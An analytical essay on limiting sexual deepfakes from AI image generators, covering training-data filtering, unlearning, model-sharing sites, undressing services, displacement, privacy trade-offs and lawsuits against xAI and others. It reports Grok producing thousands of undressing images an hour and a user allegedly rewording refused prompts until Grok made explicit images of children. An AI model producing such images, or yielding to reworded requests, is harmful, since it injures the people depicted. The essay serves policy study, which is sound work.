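Casper and colleagues thought somebody would have released such a model eventually, but that a delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers time to prepare. The United States didn't enact a federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes until May 2025, almost three years after the release, so a delay of a few months would have achieved little by itself.

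Stable Diffusion's files came with a filter for sexual images that users can remove. The filter helps a teacher who doesn't want a nude to appear on the classroom screen by accident, but it won't stop a man who wants to make a fake nude of his colleague.

### Limits inside the model

Unlike a filter supplied with the files, a limit in the training data or the weights stays with every copy of the model.

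Stability AI's releases offer a rough test of leaving sexual pictures out of the training data. The company trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on largely unfiltered pictures from the internet. It removed adult material for version 2 in November 2022, but apparently not for SDXL, a successor released in July 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse* compares what people later shared for each model on the website Civitai.

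| Model | Adult material removed before training | Search results for sexual images | Altered models tagged as sexual | Sexual models for each harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Most of the fall from more than 179,000 search results to 128 came from users largely abandoning version 2, rather than from the filtering itself. The ratios in the last column imply that people shared about 76,000 harmless altered models based on version 1 and only about 930 based on version 2. Some users complained online that version 2 was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. The share of altered models that were sexual fell from about 33% to 17%. This is a better measure of how filtering changed the mix of uses, though it also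 depends on which users stayed.

Users could abandon version 2 because version 1 was still available. The filtering probably made version 2 a bad tool for fake nudes, but it protected few people from version 1. Stability AI would have achieved more by filtering the first version, before anyone had a good open model to go back to. The search results also include sexual pictures of invented people, so they don't measure abuse.

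Filtering a model's training data doesn't always deter abusers. Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content from all the training data for Wan, its open video generator, but gave few details. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) nevertheless attributed to Wan 66.5% of the sexual AI videos it collected from the forum 4chan. Users can still fine-tune Wan on sexual material.

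A maker can also remove a concept, such as nudity, from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. With most current techniques, a limited amount of further training can partly restore the concept. Some newer techniques last longer. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes one from 2025 with which models resisted up to 2,500 steps (single adjustments of the weights) of further training on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. Restoring the concept therefore takes more training but is still possible.

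The difficulty of removing a limit from an open model matters less if one skilled person can remove it and share the altered copy with everyone else. Such limits are therefore much more useful when altered copies are hard to find.

Before releasing a model, makers could also test how well its limits survive further training. Only two of the developers of ten popular open video generators reported filtering any sexual content out of their training data, one of them in an email. None described removing concepts from the finished model or testing it after further training, though some may have done more than they reported.

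### Altered models and undressing sites

The main sources of altered models are Civitai and Hugging Face, a more general site for sharing AI models. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost all of their nearly 35,000 deepfake model variants on Civitai. Civitai's users had uploaded 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, although some depicted people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers examined about 2,000 deepfake variants from both sites more closely and found that 96% depicted women.

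Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the Civitai models. One account had uploaded 975 of them, and about half had uploaded just one model each, so banning the most active accounts would have removed much of the supply, at least temporarily. Civitai also lets users offer money for particular kinds of AI-generated media, a system that Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) study in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*.

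Customers of undressing sites don't have to choose or run a model themselves. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports more than 200 such services. Some charge as little as six cents an image, according to a study that Cui and colleagues cite. Many sell credits under names like "gems" and pay a commission to people who bring in customers. One service claims that people who bring it customers have earned $2.6 million, a figure that Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* could not confirm.

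Nonconsensual nude generators together bring in more than $36 million, according to an estimate by the publication Indicator cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

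Nudifier sites depend heavily on ordinary companies. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, examined 85 of them and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 53 let users sign in with Google. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase or other firms, either directly or through an intermediary. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for undressing tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, and such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores.

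How much abuse moves from restricted tools to unrestricted ones depends partly on companies that make no abusive pictures themselves. People who object that users will just switch tools usually treat access to the unrestricted ones as fixed. But a teenager whom ChatGPT has refused is more likely to find and use an undressing site if Instagram advertises it and he can log in with his school Google account.

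### What happened when suppliers withdrew

In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography. Members of the deepfake community then organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face forbade such models in its rules but left some up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

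Five thousand is about one seventh of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. The ban made the models harder to come across, but people who knew where to look could still get many of them. Cui and colleagues followed links that 4chan users had posted to 1,451 sexual models and found nearly all of them on a single archive site, which the paper doesn't name. Hugging Face or Civitai had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

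Researchers have studied the closure of the forum MrDeepfakes more carefully. The forum had over 650,000 users when it shut down in early May 2025, and its operators said an essential service provider had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a federal crime.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, estimated how the closure of MrDeepfakes affected three other forums. To estimate what would have happened if it had stayed open, they combined each forum's sections for other kinds of pornography into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the closure. Any gap that opened between the two afterwards was their estimate of the effect.

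Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that the deepfake section of one forum, which they call Website A, received 737 more posts a week than expected. A section of 4chan where people request sexual images received 3,294 more, and the AI section of a third forum received 103 more. The researchers conclude that activity had moved rather than declined.

The increase on Website A is too large for that explanation alone. MrDeepfakes had accumulated 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if every contributor had moved to Website A, they would have had to post more than five times as often as the MrDeepfakes average to account for the increase. MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last months, but something else was probably increasing the numbers as well. AI generators were improving throughout 2025, which would increase posts in the deepfake sections much more than in the sections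 for ordinary pornography, so comparing the two can't remove that effect.

The timing also makes the effect of the closure hard to isolate. The increase on Website A began in March, weeks before the vote and the closure, perhaps because a British law on illegal content was coming into force. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April and was still recovering. The study gives good reason to doubt that closing one site reduced the total, but it can't show how many people moved, because it didn't follow individuals. It also measured where people share and request fakes, not which tools they use to make them.

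Some users do move elsewhere when a service restricts them. MrDeepfakes started about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. But a forum's members know one another's usernames and can agree on a new meeting place, while people whom ChatGPT refuses don't know of one another.

### Grok and the undressing sites

The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours on January 5 and 6, 2026, when many people were using Grok to undress people in images. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. The full article, carried by The Star (2026), reported that the "other top five websites" for such content "averaged 79" new undressing images an hour.

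It isn't clear whether 79 is the number for each site or the total for all five. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* took it as the total, which would mean that Grok made about 85 times as many as the five sites together. If each site made 79, Grok made about 17 times as many as all five.

Either way, the difference suggests that convenience matters a great deal. The undressing sites were open throughout the craze, yet many people apparently made such pictures only when they could do it by typing a reply. If the existence of other tools made each tool's design irrelevant, Grok's new editing feature should have attracted few people beyond the undressing sites' existing customers.

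However, the comparison can't prove this. The Grok count included suggestive pictures, such as people in bikinis, which few customers would pay an undressing site to make. Convenience also wasn't the only difference, because Grok was free, its pictures had an audience, and Musk was promoting it.

Undressing sites also deliver many of their pictures privately, where researchers can't count them. Visit counts aren't enough to work out how much bigger Grok was. Indicator reported 10 million visits to ten sites in October 2025, or about 13,400 an hour. The ten sites would have matched Grok's 6,700 pictures an hour if half of those visits had produced a picture, but they would have made only about 134 an hour if one visit in a hundred had.

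Traffic to undressing sites after X tightened Grok's limits in mid-January would be better evidence. If most of the abusive users had switched, those sites should have gained many visitors within days, but nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison. Some Grok users were clearly committed enough to look elsewhere. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes Telegram groups that traded tips for making sexual deepfakes with Grok. One member complained that people who made them openly under women's posts would ruin the tool for everyone else.

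### How much abuse moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly for burglary, theft and other offences in physical places. The fullest review is Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), which examined 102 evaluations of measures that made crime harder or riskier. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26% showed some displacement, while in 27% crime also fell in places or ways that the measure hadn't covered. When crime did move to another area, it usually rose there by less than it fell in the original one.

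The West German motorcycle thefts are a good example because thieves had an obvious alternative. Annual motorcycle thefts fell by almost 100,000 between 1980 and 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts were lower in 1986 than in 1980. A car was more useful to most thieves than a motorcycle, but it was harder to steal.

Opening another website takes far less effort than learning to steal a car, so these results probably understate displacement between image tools. Online piracy is a closer comparison. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The pirated copies were still online, but some people didn't bother to look for them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people can buy a film legally but not a fake nude of a classmate.

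Requests on 4chan show how much skill and effort still matter. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests for sexual fakes in 41 days, about three quarters of them for people who weren't celebrities. The requesters could have downloaded the same free models as the forum's suppliers, or paid an undressing site a few cents, but they posted a photo and waited for a stranger to make the fake. Cui and colleagues found a matching picture for only 22.6% of the requests. The true share is probably higher, because their program missed pictures in which the face was unclear, and some requesters may have gone to an undressing site afterwards. Still, many people who have decided to abuse someone evidently don't find the alternatives as easy to use as the objection implies.

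A rough estimate is possible if we separate occasional abusers from habitual ones. In the Grok data that Fontana and colleagues collected, repeat offenders made 56% of the abusive images and everyone else made 44%. Suppose that a strict limit had stopped them all, and that 80% of the habitual users' images but only 10% of the others' had then moved to another tool. The share that moved would be

0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.10 = 0.49

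or about half. The 80% and 10% are guesses. If the shares were 95% and 40%, about 71% would have moved, and the limit would still have prevented more than a quarter of the abuse.

Displacement is probably much higher for child sexual abuse material. Many people who make it already train models on their own computers, and they have strong reasons to avoid a hosted service that keeps records. Filters in ChatGPT can still stop careless or curious users, but limits built into open models and action against sites that share altered copies of those models are likely to matter more for stopping the rest.

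These estimates are uncertain because nobody seems to have studied what people do after an image generator refuses their request. We don't know how many give up, how many reword the request and how many go to an undressing site, or whether those who switch make as many pictures as before. A company could learn about rewording from its own records, but following people to other services would require tracking that most users would rightly object to. Researchers could survey abusers, but the answers would be as hard to trust as those in the surveys of people who make deepfakes.

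Abuse can also change when it moves to another tool. Fewer people may see a picture from an undressing site than one that Grok posts under a woman's own photo. But the site may show her fully nude where Grok would have shown her in a bikini, and she may never find out who has the picture.

A company can have a reason to refuse a man who asks for a fake nude of a colleague, even if he is certain to get the picture elsewhere. A locksmith who suspects that a customer is a burglar shouldn't cut the key just because another locksmith would. But this reason concerns only what the company takes part in. If refusing the man does nothing for the colleague, this reason can still justify turning him away, but it hardly justifies a filter that also turns away a medical illustrator every working day.

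## What each approach costs in privacy

A service can only refuse to make a man a fake nude of his colleague if it examines what he sends. It can't identify him in advance, so it has to examine what everyone else sends too. Defenders of open tools can fairly count this loss of privacy against built-in limits. For example, a nurse who uploads a photo of herself for a leaflet on breast checks might not want a company to study it.

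The colleague could also lose privacy, although she never sent the company anything. Protecting her doesn't have to take much privacy from the nurse, because how much the nurse loses depends mostly on what the company keeps after the check and who can see it.

### The person in the picture

After the Grok affair, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, considered whether a fake nude can breach a woman's privacy even though it reveals nothing true about her body. PIPEDA, the country's privacy law for businesses, covers "information about an identifiable individual". In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), his office found that a deepfake qualifies because it appears to be about a particular person, even if what it shows is false. Privacy laws have long applied to false information, since they let people correct it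 in their files.

The office then concluded that a company needs the express consent of the person depicted, because sexual information is sensitive, people who post a holiday photo don't expect a stranger to turn it into a nude, and they can lose their jobs or be blackmailed as a result. X and xAI had no process for getting this consent. They replied that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that the user collected and used the photo, for personal or artistic purposes. The office disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, ran it as a business and themselves took in the photos.

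PIPEDA also limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The office accepted that offering an image generator is a legitimate purpose, but said that offering one that makes sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented is not. It conceded that verifying consent might be impractical on a service like X, but said the companies should then have built in safeguards strong enough to prevent the pictures. Their failure to do so was therefore part of the breach. xAI had considered the danger beforehand, but rated the occasional sexual deepfake as a "low" risk in its privacy assessment.

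The definition of personal information is broad enough to cover a caricature of a prime minister, which might worry satirists. But the investigation dealt only with sexualised deepfakes, and the conclusions depend on how sensitive and harmful those are. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, draws the wider lesson that developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse of their systems.

The June 11, 2026 report is final but doesn't bind the companies. The office called the complaint well-founded and still unresolved because X and xAI hadn't shown that their new safeguards worked. The companies disputed the conclusions but promised quarterly reports and independent audits. They refused to suspend the image generator in the meantime. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said, as quoted in Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The commissioner can't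 issue orders or impose fines and is asking for both powers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

The findings also help explain why sexualised pictures from Grok's public account became rarer in January. xAI said it had blocked that account from making sexual deepfakes on January 8, six days before X announced a block. The earlier date makes filters a likelier cause of the fall that AI Forensics measured by January 13.

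European regulators took a similar approach. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office asked X and xAI on January 7 how they were complying with data protection law, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026), and later opened an investigation. Ireland's regulator is examining whether X assessed the risks and designed the tool to protect people's data. *Collateral Damage* (May 2026), by Privacy International, a charity best known for opposing surveillance, argues that the affair led regulators to treat the pictures as possibly unlawful uses of personal data, and not merely as offensive content for moderators to remove. The article doesn't discuss how closely companies should watch their users to prevent such pictures.

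### Who looks at a request

Software does nearly all the checking. Besides running its filters, OpenAI compares uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI says it told the office of US Senator Jeanne Shaheen that it checks all image uploads against the list from Take It Down, unless a customer meets strict conditions for an exemption. Take It Down, a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, lets people list the fingerprint of a nude image of themselves taken before they were 18, without sending anyone the picture. This matching reveals very little about other users, because a holiday photo matches nothing on the list.

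OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that its experts review possible child abuse only after a program has flagged it. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff who check a flagged account look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time. When abuse is rare, most flags are mistaken, and one mistaken flag can expose much more than the request that caused it.

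Google's staff and contractors also read some conversations to improve its products, even without any suspicion of abuse. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says the company disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. That helps with a typed question, but a woman who uploads a photo of herself in a swimsuit is still recognisable.

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover, but not to search for it. In September 2025 OpenAI said it banned users who uploaded or requested such material and reported every instance to the National Center. The warnings it introduced in November 2026 seem to soften this policy for people who look for such material. According to OpenAI, a report can include the picture and information about the user and the child, and the National Center passes it to the police. The company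 sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). This increase of about 79-fold doesn't measure the rise in abuse, because the number of users was growing, detection may have improved, and several reports can concern the same person.

A mistaken report can do serious damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures in his online storage. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

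OpenAI reports threats of violence to the police when staff see an imminent and credible risk to others. In June 2025 its software flagged the account of a person who later carried out the deadly attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to OpenAI, staff reviewed and banned the account but decided it didn't meet the threshold for telling the police. Even a company that reads people's conversations can misjudge what they will do. A lower threshold might have helped in that case, but the police would also get more reports about people who were only writing thrillers or venting anger.

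Neither rule covers a request for a fake nude of an adult. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets the company share data with the authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law, but doesn't require it to.

### What the companies keep

The main rules for three services are as follows. The ChatGPT rules come from OpenAI's privacy policy and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Grok rules come from xAI's terms and privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, and from Comparitech's *Is Grok safe*.

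| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | Until the user deletes them, then up to about 30 days |
| Temporary or private chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | Up to 30 days |
| What the company may keep longer | Banned content and accounts, data it must keep by law | Chats seen by human reviewers (up to three years), some security and abuse records | Data it must keep by law, for example under a court order |

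Most of this storage isn't needed for filtering. Google keeps chats for about 18 months by default. If the user has turned off the setting that saves their activity, it keeps them for 72 hours, which it says it uses to answer the user and to protect people. A study described in Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* found that six leading American companies use what people type to improve their models, and that not all of them let people opt out. These companies would have a commercial reason to keep the nurse's photo even if they had no filters.

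Safety work can also lead companies to keep user data longer. In 2026, Anthropic began keeping data from two of its models for 30 days, even though it had agreed with several business customers to keep none, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A company that wants to spot abuse across many image requests has the same reason to keep them, though Anthropic's two models are not image generators.

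Deleting a chat may not delete a photo uploaded to it. ChatGPT can save the picture to a separate library, where it stays unless the user deletes it there too, and Comparitech describes a similar arrangement at Grok. Desktop apps don't necessarily keep files on the user's computer. ChatGPT's Mac app stores uploads in the cloud and ties them to the user's account, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*.

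Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. On May 13, 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and ones that users had deleted themselves. The company didn't tell users until June 5, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. People who deleted pictures during those weeks had good reason to think they were gone.

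Police requests have been rare by comparison. OpenAI reports that in the second half of 2025 it received 75 government requests for the content of people's chats and handed over data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. It received another 224 requests for details such as names and payment records, and complied with 146. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they would probably grow if governments relied on such records to punish people who make fake nudes.

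### Why punishment needs records

Relying on users means nobody inspects their requests beforehand, but the service still has to keep records about them. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself and doesn't know who made it. To identify that person through the tool, the police must link the picture to a service, then to an account, and then to a person. They can do this only if the service kept the request and knew who sent it. The service can't predict which pictures will lead to complaints, so it has to keep everyone's requests.

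A system that depends on tracing can't let people erase their requests, either. Under OpenAI's ordinary rules, if a man deletes his chat, the company's copy should disappear within 30 days, but his colleague might not find the picture for months. The system would have to keep every user's deleted chats, as the court order forced OpenAI to do, or let careful abusers escape.

xAI's own plans relied partly on tracing. It limited what people could do with Grok without logging in, so that misuse would more often come from a "verifiable" account that it could ban. But when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked how many harmful deepfakes people had made with Grok's separate app and website, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell. On X, where other people can see the pictures, reports from Canadian users had led to the removal of 126 posts by March 6. Reports can't do much about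 pictures that nobody except the abuser has seen.

Defenders of open tools reasonably reply that the police often don't need the tool's records. If a boy passes a fake nude around his school, there are witnesses, and the picture is on his phone. A website where he posted it may also have records. In cases like this, punishing him doesn't reduce the privacy of the image generator's other users. The tool's records matter mainly when the abuser is anonymous, which is also when the threat of punishment is weakest without them.

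### Designs that reveal less

A filter can check a picture without storing it. Apple's Communication Safety feature does this on children's phones. It checks photos that the child receives or is about to send, blurs any that contain nudity and shows a warning, and Apple never learns of it. An image service could similarly refuse a request and delete it within seconds. The nurse might still be wrongly refused, but nobody would have a record of her photo.

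A service that kept no records couldn't tell when the same person had tried 20 wordings of a request, so it couldn't ban him or help the police. It would also find it harder to correct the filter's mistakes, because it would have no examples to study. And a company in the United States couldn't just erase child abuse material it had discovered, because it must report it.

Storing only flagged requests is a compromise. In the example of a million requests with 1,000 abusive ones, the service would store 10,940, or about 1.1%. But 9,990 of those would be harmless, and many would be intimate or medical. The service would also not store the 50 abusive requests that the filter missed, so if one of them produced the fake nude that the colleague later finds, the company would have no record of it. Deleting stored requests quickly and letting staff see only the flagged request would reduce the harm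 to people like the nurse.

A company could cover the missed cases by keeping a fingerprint of each finished picture with an account number, instead of the picture and prompt. When the colleague complained, it could look up the fake and find the account. Someone who crops or redraws the picture might escape. A government could also use the same lookup to find out who had mocked a minister, so the company should require a court order before it connects a fingerprint to a name.

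Full logs make it easiest to trace abuse and detect when it is repeated. They also intrude most on both people's privacy, because they store the colleague's photo with the man's request to undress her. If hackers or a curious employee got into the log, she could be humiliated a second time. Companies may also collect more than users realise. In one test described by Axios, Grok Build, a coding tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk then promised to delete all user data uploaded up to that point.

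Identity checks attach a name to each logged request, which helps the police but puts everyone in the log at greater risk. The identity documents can also be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age. An age check can reveal far less if an outside company confirms only that the user is over 18 and then deletes the document. That would keep children out of an adult mode, but it wouldn't help to trace the man or stop him from opening another account after a ban.

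Checking whether a depicted person has consented also reduces that person's privacy. To confirm that a woman has agreed to appear in a picture, the service needs proof of who she is, such as a recording of her face. Someone who has never used an image generator might reasonably resent having to give one a recording of her face to stop other people from making pictures of her.

Users get the most privacy when they generate images on their own devices. Draw Things, an app for Macs, iPhones and iPads, can run models such as Stable Diffusion locally, so the prompt and photo don't have to leave the device. A nurse could use it to make her leaflet without showing her photo to any company. But a man could misuse his colleague's photo just as privately, with no account to ban and no record for the police to request.

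Some limits can still work on a device. Apple's Image Playground, released for iPhones in December 2024, made its pictures on the phone and at first offered only cartoon-like styles. That limit prevented realistic fakes without Apple having to see anyone's requests. It also ruled out many harmless uses, such as a realistic picture of a new haircut. An app can also include a filter that runs on the device, which is harder to remove from a locked-down phone than from a program on an ordinary computer.

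A local filter becomes much more intrusive if it reports what it finds. In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its online storage, and to alert the company after a certain number of matches. Privacy groups objected that governments could demand that Apple add other pictures to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

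## Whether punishing users afterwards can replace limits in the tool

Relying on users works only if abusive users expect consequences. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of his colleague with a tool that refuses nothing. He can be punished only if someone finds the picture and traces it to him, his act is illegal, and a court can reach him. His colleague also needs a remedy, such as removal of the picture and compensation, which a prison sentence doesn't provide.

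His risk of punishment is the product of several chances. If she finds the picture half of the time, can prove half of the time that he made it, and prosecutors take up half of the cases she can prove, the risk is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one in eight. These numbers are invented, but they show how a threat can be weak even when no single step is hopeless.

### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

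On July 14, 2026, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina. Police had arrested him and three other men earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026). *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) called the suit one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material. No court has tested xAI's allegations against Harwood.

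xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and uploaded ordinary photos of adults and children. Grok "refused to follow the prompts", the company says in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). He then allegedly changed the wording and tried again, repeatedly, until he had sexually explicit pictures. xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

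If this account is true, the refusals make it easier to hold Harwood responsible, because someone whose requests were refused many times can hardly claim he didn't know he was doing something forbidden. A filter can therefore help with punishment even when it fails to prevent the abuse.

The same account is awkward for xAI, because a tool that recognises and refuses abusive requests isn't neutral in the way a pen is. xAI's real argument is that its safeguards were reasonable and a determined man got round them. Whether they were reasonable is a separate question from Harwood's guilt. A service could, for example, lock an account after several refused requests for sexual pictures of a child, although his alleged false identities would have made that less effective.

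Tech Brew compares the case with Microsoft's 2024 case against a group that allegedly stole customers' access codes and hacked the company's DALL-E service to make harmful images. xAI itself says that Harwood used Grok's ordinary text box, and nothing suggests that he hacked the tool.

xAI wants the court to declare that he broke its terms of service, award it damages and bar him from Grok permanently. It also wants him to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue the company. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* found no sign that any of them had. For a man already facing criminal charges of this kind, losing access to a chatbot adds very little to the threat.

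A suit like this could frighten other users more, because the terms make users responsible for any claim arising from their use of the service, whether or not they committed a crime. A man who made a bikini picture of his colleague in a place where that was legal could still face a large bill. But xAI could use the same clause against a satirist whose cartoon broke one of its rules. Techdirt's writer has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do, but objected to this suit because Musk had promoted using Grok to put people in bikinis.

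The terms may not bind every user, either, because a company that wants to punish users under a contract must first show that they agreed to it. In a privacy case, a federal judge in California found that a Grok user "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause on where to sue, PPC Land reported. Someone who had opened several accounts might find it harder to say he had missed the terms.

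### One arrest for every 300 reports

xAI stated in the suit that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is one arrest for every 302 reports. It would be wrong to conclude that one offender in 302 is convicted, or even that one in 302 is caught.

An arrest isn't a conviction. Several reports can also concern the same person. If there were five reports per person on average, the 73,604 reports would cover about 14,700 people, and police would have arrested one in 60 of them. Investigations take time, so many reports from the spring could not have led to an arrest by mid-July. Police don't always tell a company what came of its report, which may be why xAI wrote "at least". Some reports are presumably mistaken and should never lead to an arrest.

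These points suggest that the risk for a reported offender is higher than one in 302. The risk for offenders in general could still be lower, because the figures leave out those xAI didn't detect.

A large number of reports can also hide poor ones. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes the allegations of Jane Doe 4, a Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photo of her at about the age of 11. According to her complaint, xAI sent the National Center a single tip that left out the generated pictures, and didn't supply the IP address identifying the stepfather's internet connection despite several official requests.

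The National Center wrote in March that many companies' reports lack the information police need to act, because the law doesn't require it. A few hundred complete reports might lead to more arrests than thousands of incomplete ones. Better reports would make punishment more credible without new limits on what users can make, though they would depend on the records companies keep.

The reports and arrests concern child sexual abuse material, so they don't show how often police contact people who make fake nudes of adults.

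### Suits that blame the makers

In other courts, xAI is defending itself against people who say it is responsible for what Grok makes. Their legal theories differ mainly in what a victim or a government must prove.

Under the American law of defective design, a manufacturer can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product, usually if a safer design was feasible. A woman in South Carolina made this claim in a proposed class action on January 23, 2026, after Grok altered a photo of her, fully clothed, to show her in a bikini. The picture stayed on X for three days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). She alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't remove sexual and abusive material from its training data. If she is right, the competitors' products are good evidence that a safer design was feasible.

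xAI can answer that its users misused the product. That defence is strongest when a manufacturer couldn't have expected the misuse, and it was hard not to expect it once thousands of people were asking for such pictures in public. Another possible defence is Section 230, an American law of 1996 that protects websites from most claims over material that other people provide. It is much less clear that the law protects a company whose own model made the picture and whose own account posted it.

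Jane Doe 4 is part of a separate class action that three teenagers in Tennessee began. In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant because the app used on the teenagers' photos allegedly relied on its models. They argue that Stability AI showed with version 2 of Stable Diffusion that it could make sexual images harder to produce, and that it then dropped the restriction because users disliked it. The company replied that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety isn't a top priority for it.

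The history of version 2 supports the claim that a safer design was feasible. It is harder to show that the design would have protected these teenagers, since the app's developer could have built on version 1 instead. The argument could also discourage companies from experimenting with limits, if a company that tries one and drops it looks worse in court than one that never tried. Courts can reduce that problem by comparing each company with its competitors as well as with its own past.

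Both class actions also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road. Annika Martin, a lawyer for the teenagers, called the pictures "a scourge on society". A nuisance claim suits plaintiffs who want a court to order new safeguards as well as compensation. But a fake nude mainly injures one person, and some courts have refused to extend nuisance law to products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court did so in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

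Governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which lets them sue without identifying an abuser. Baltimore sued xAI, X and SpaceX on March 24, 2026, seeking civil penalties and a court order under a city ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Casper and colleagues had pointed out that such laws do little for a woman who never used the tool. Baltimore partly avoids this problem by arguing, according to Technical.ly, that X's own users risk seeing Grok's sexual pictures and having their photos altered. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told the outlet that cities often do better when they rely on state law.

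Virginia and Oregon have such laws, and both sued on November 23. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that the authorities should prosecute the individuals responsible "to the fullest extent of the law".

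The Labour MP Jess Asato sued in London in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, after users made Grok produce sexualised pictures of her. In July she also asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*. Blocking such edits for everyone would be simpler than looking for her face in every upload. Her case was still open in late October, when Tech Times UK described it in *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

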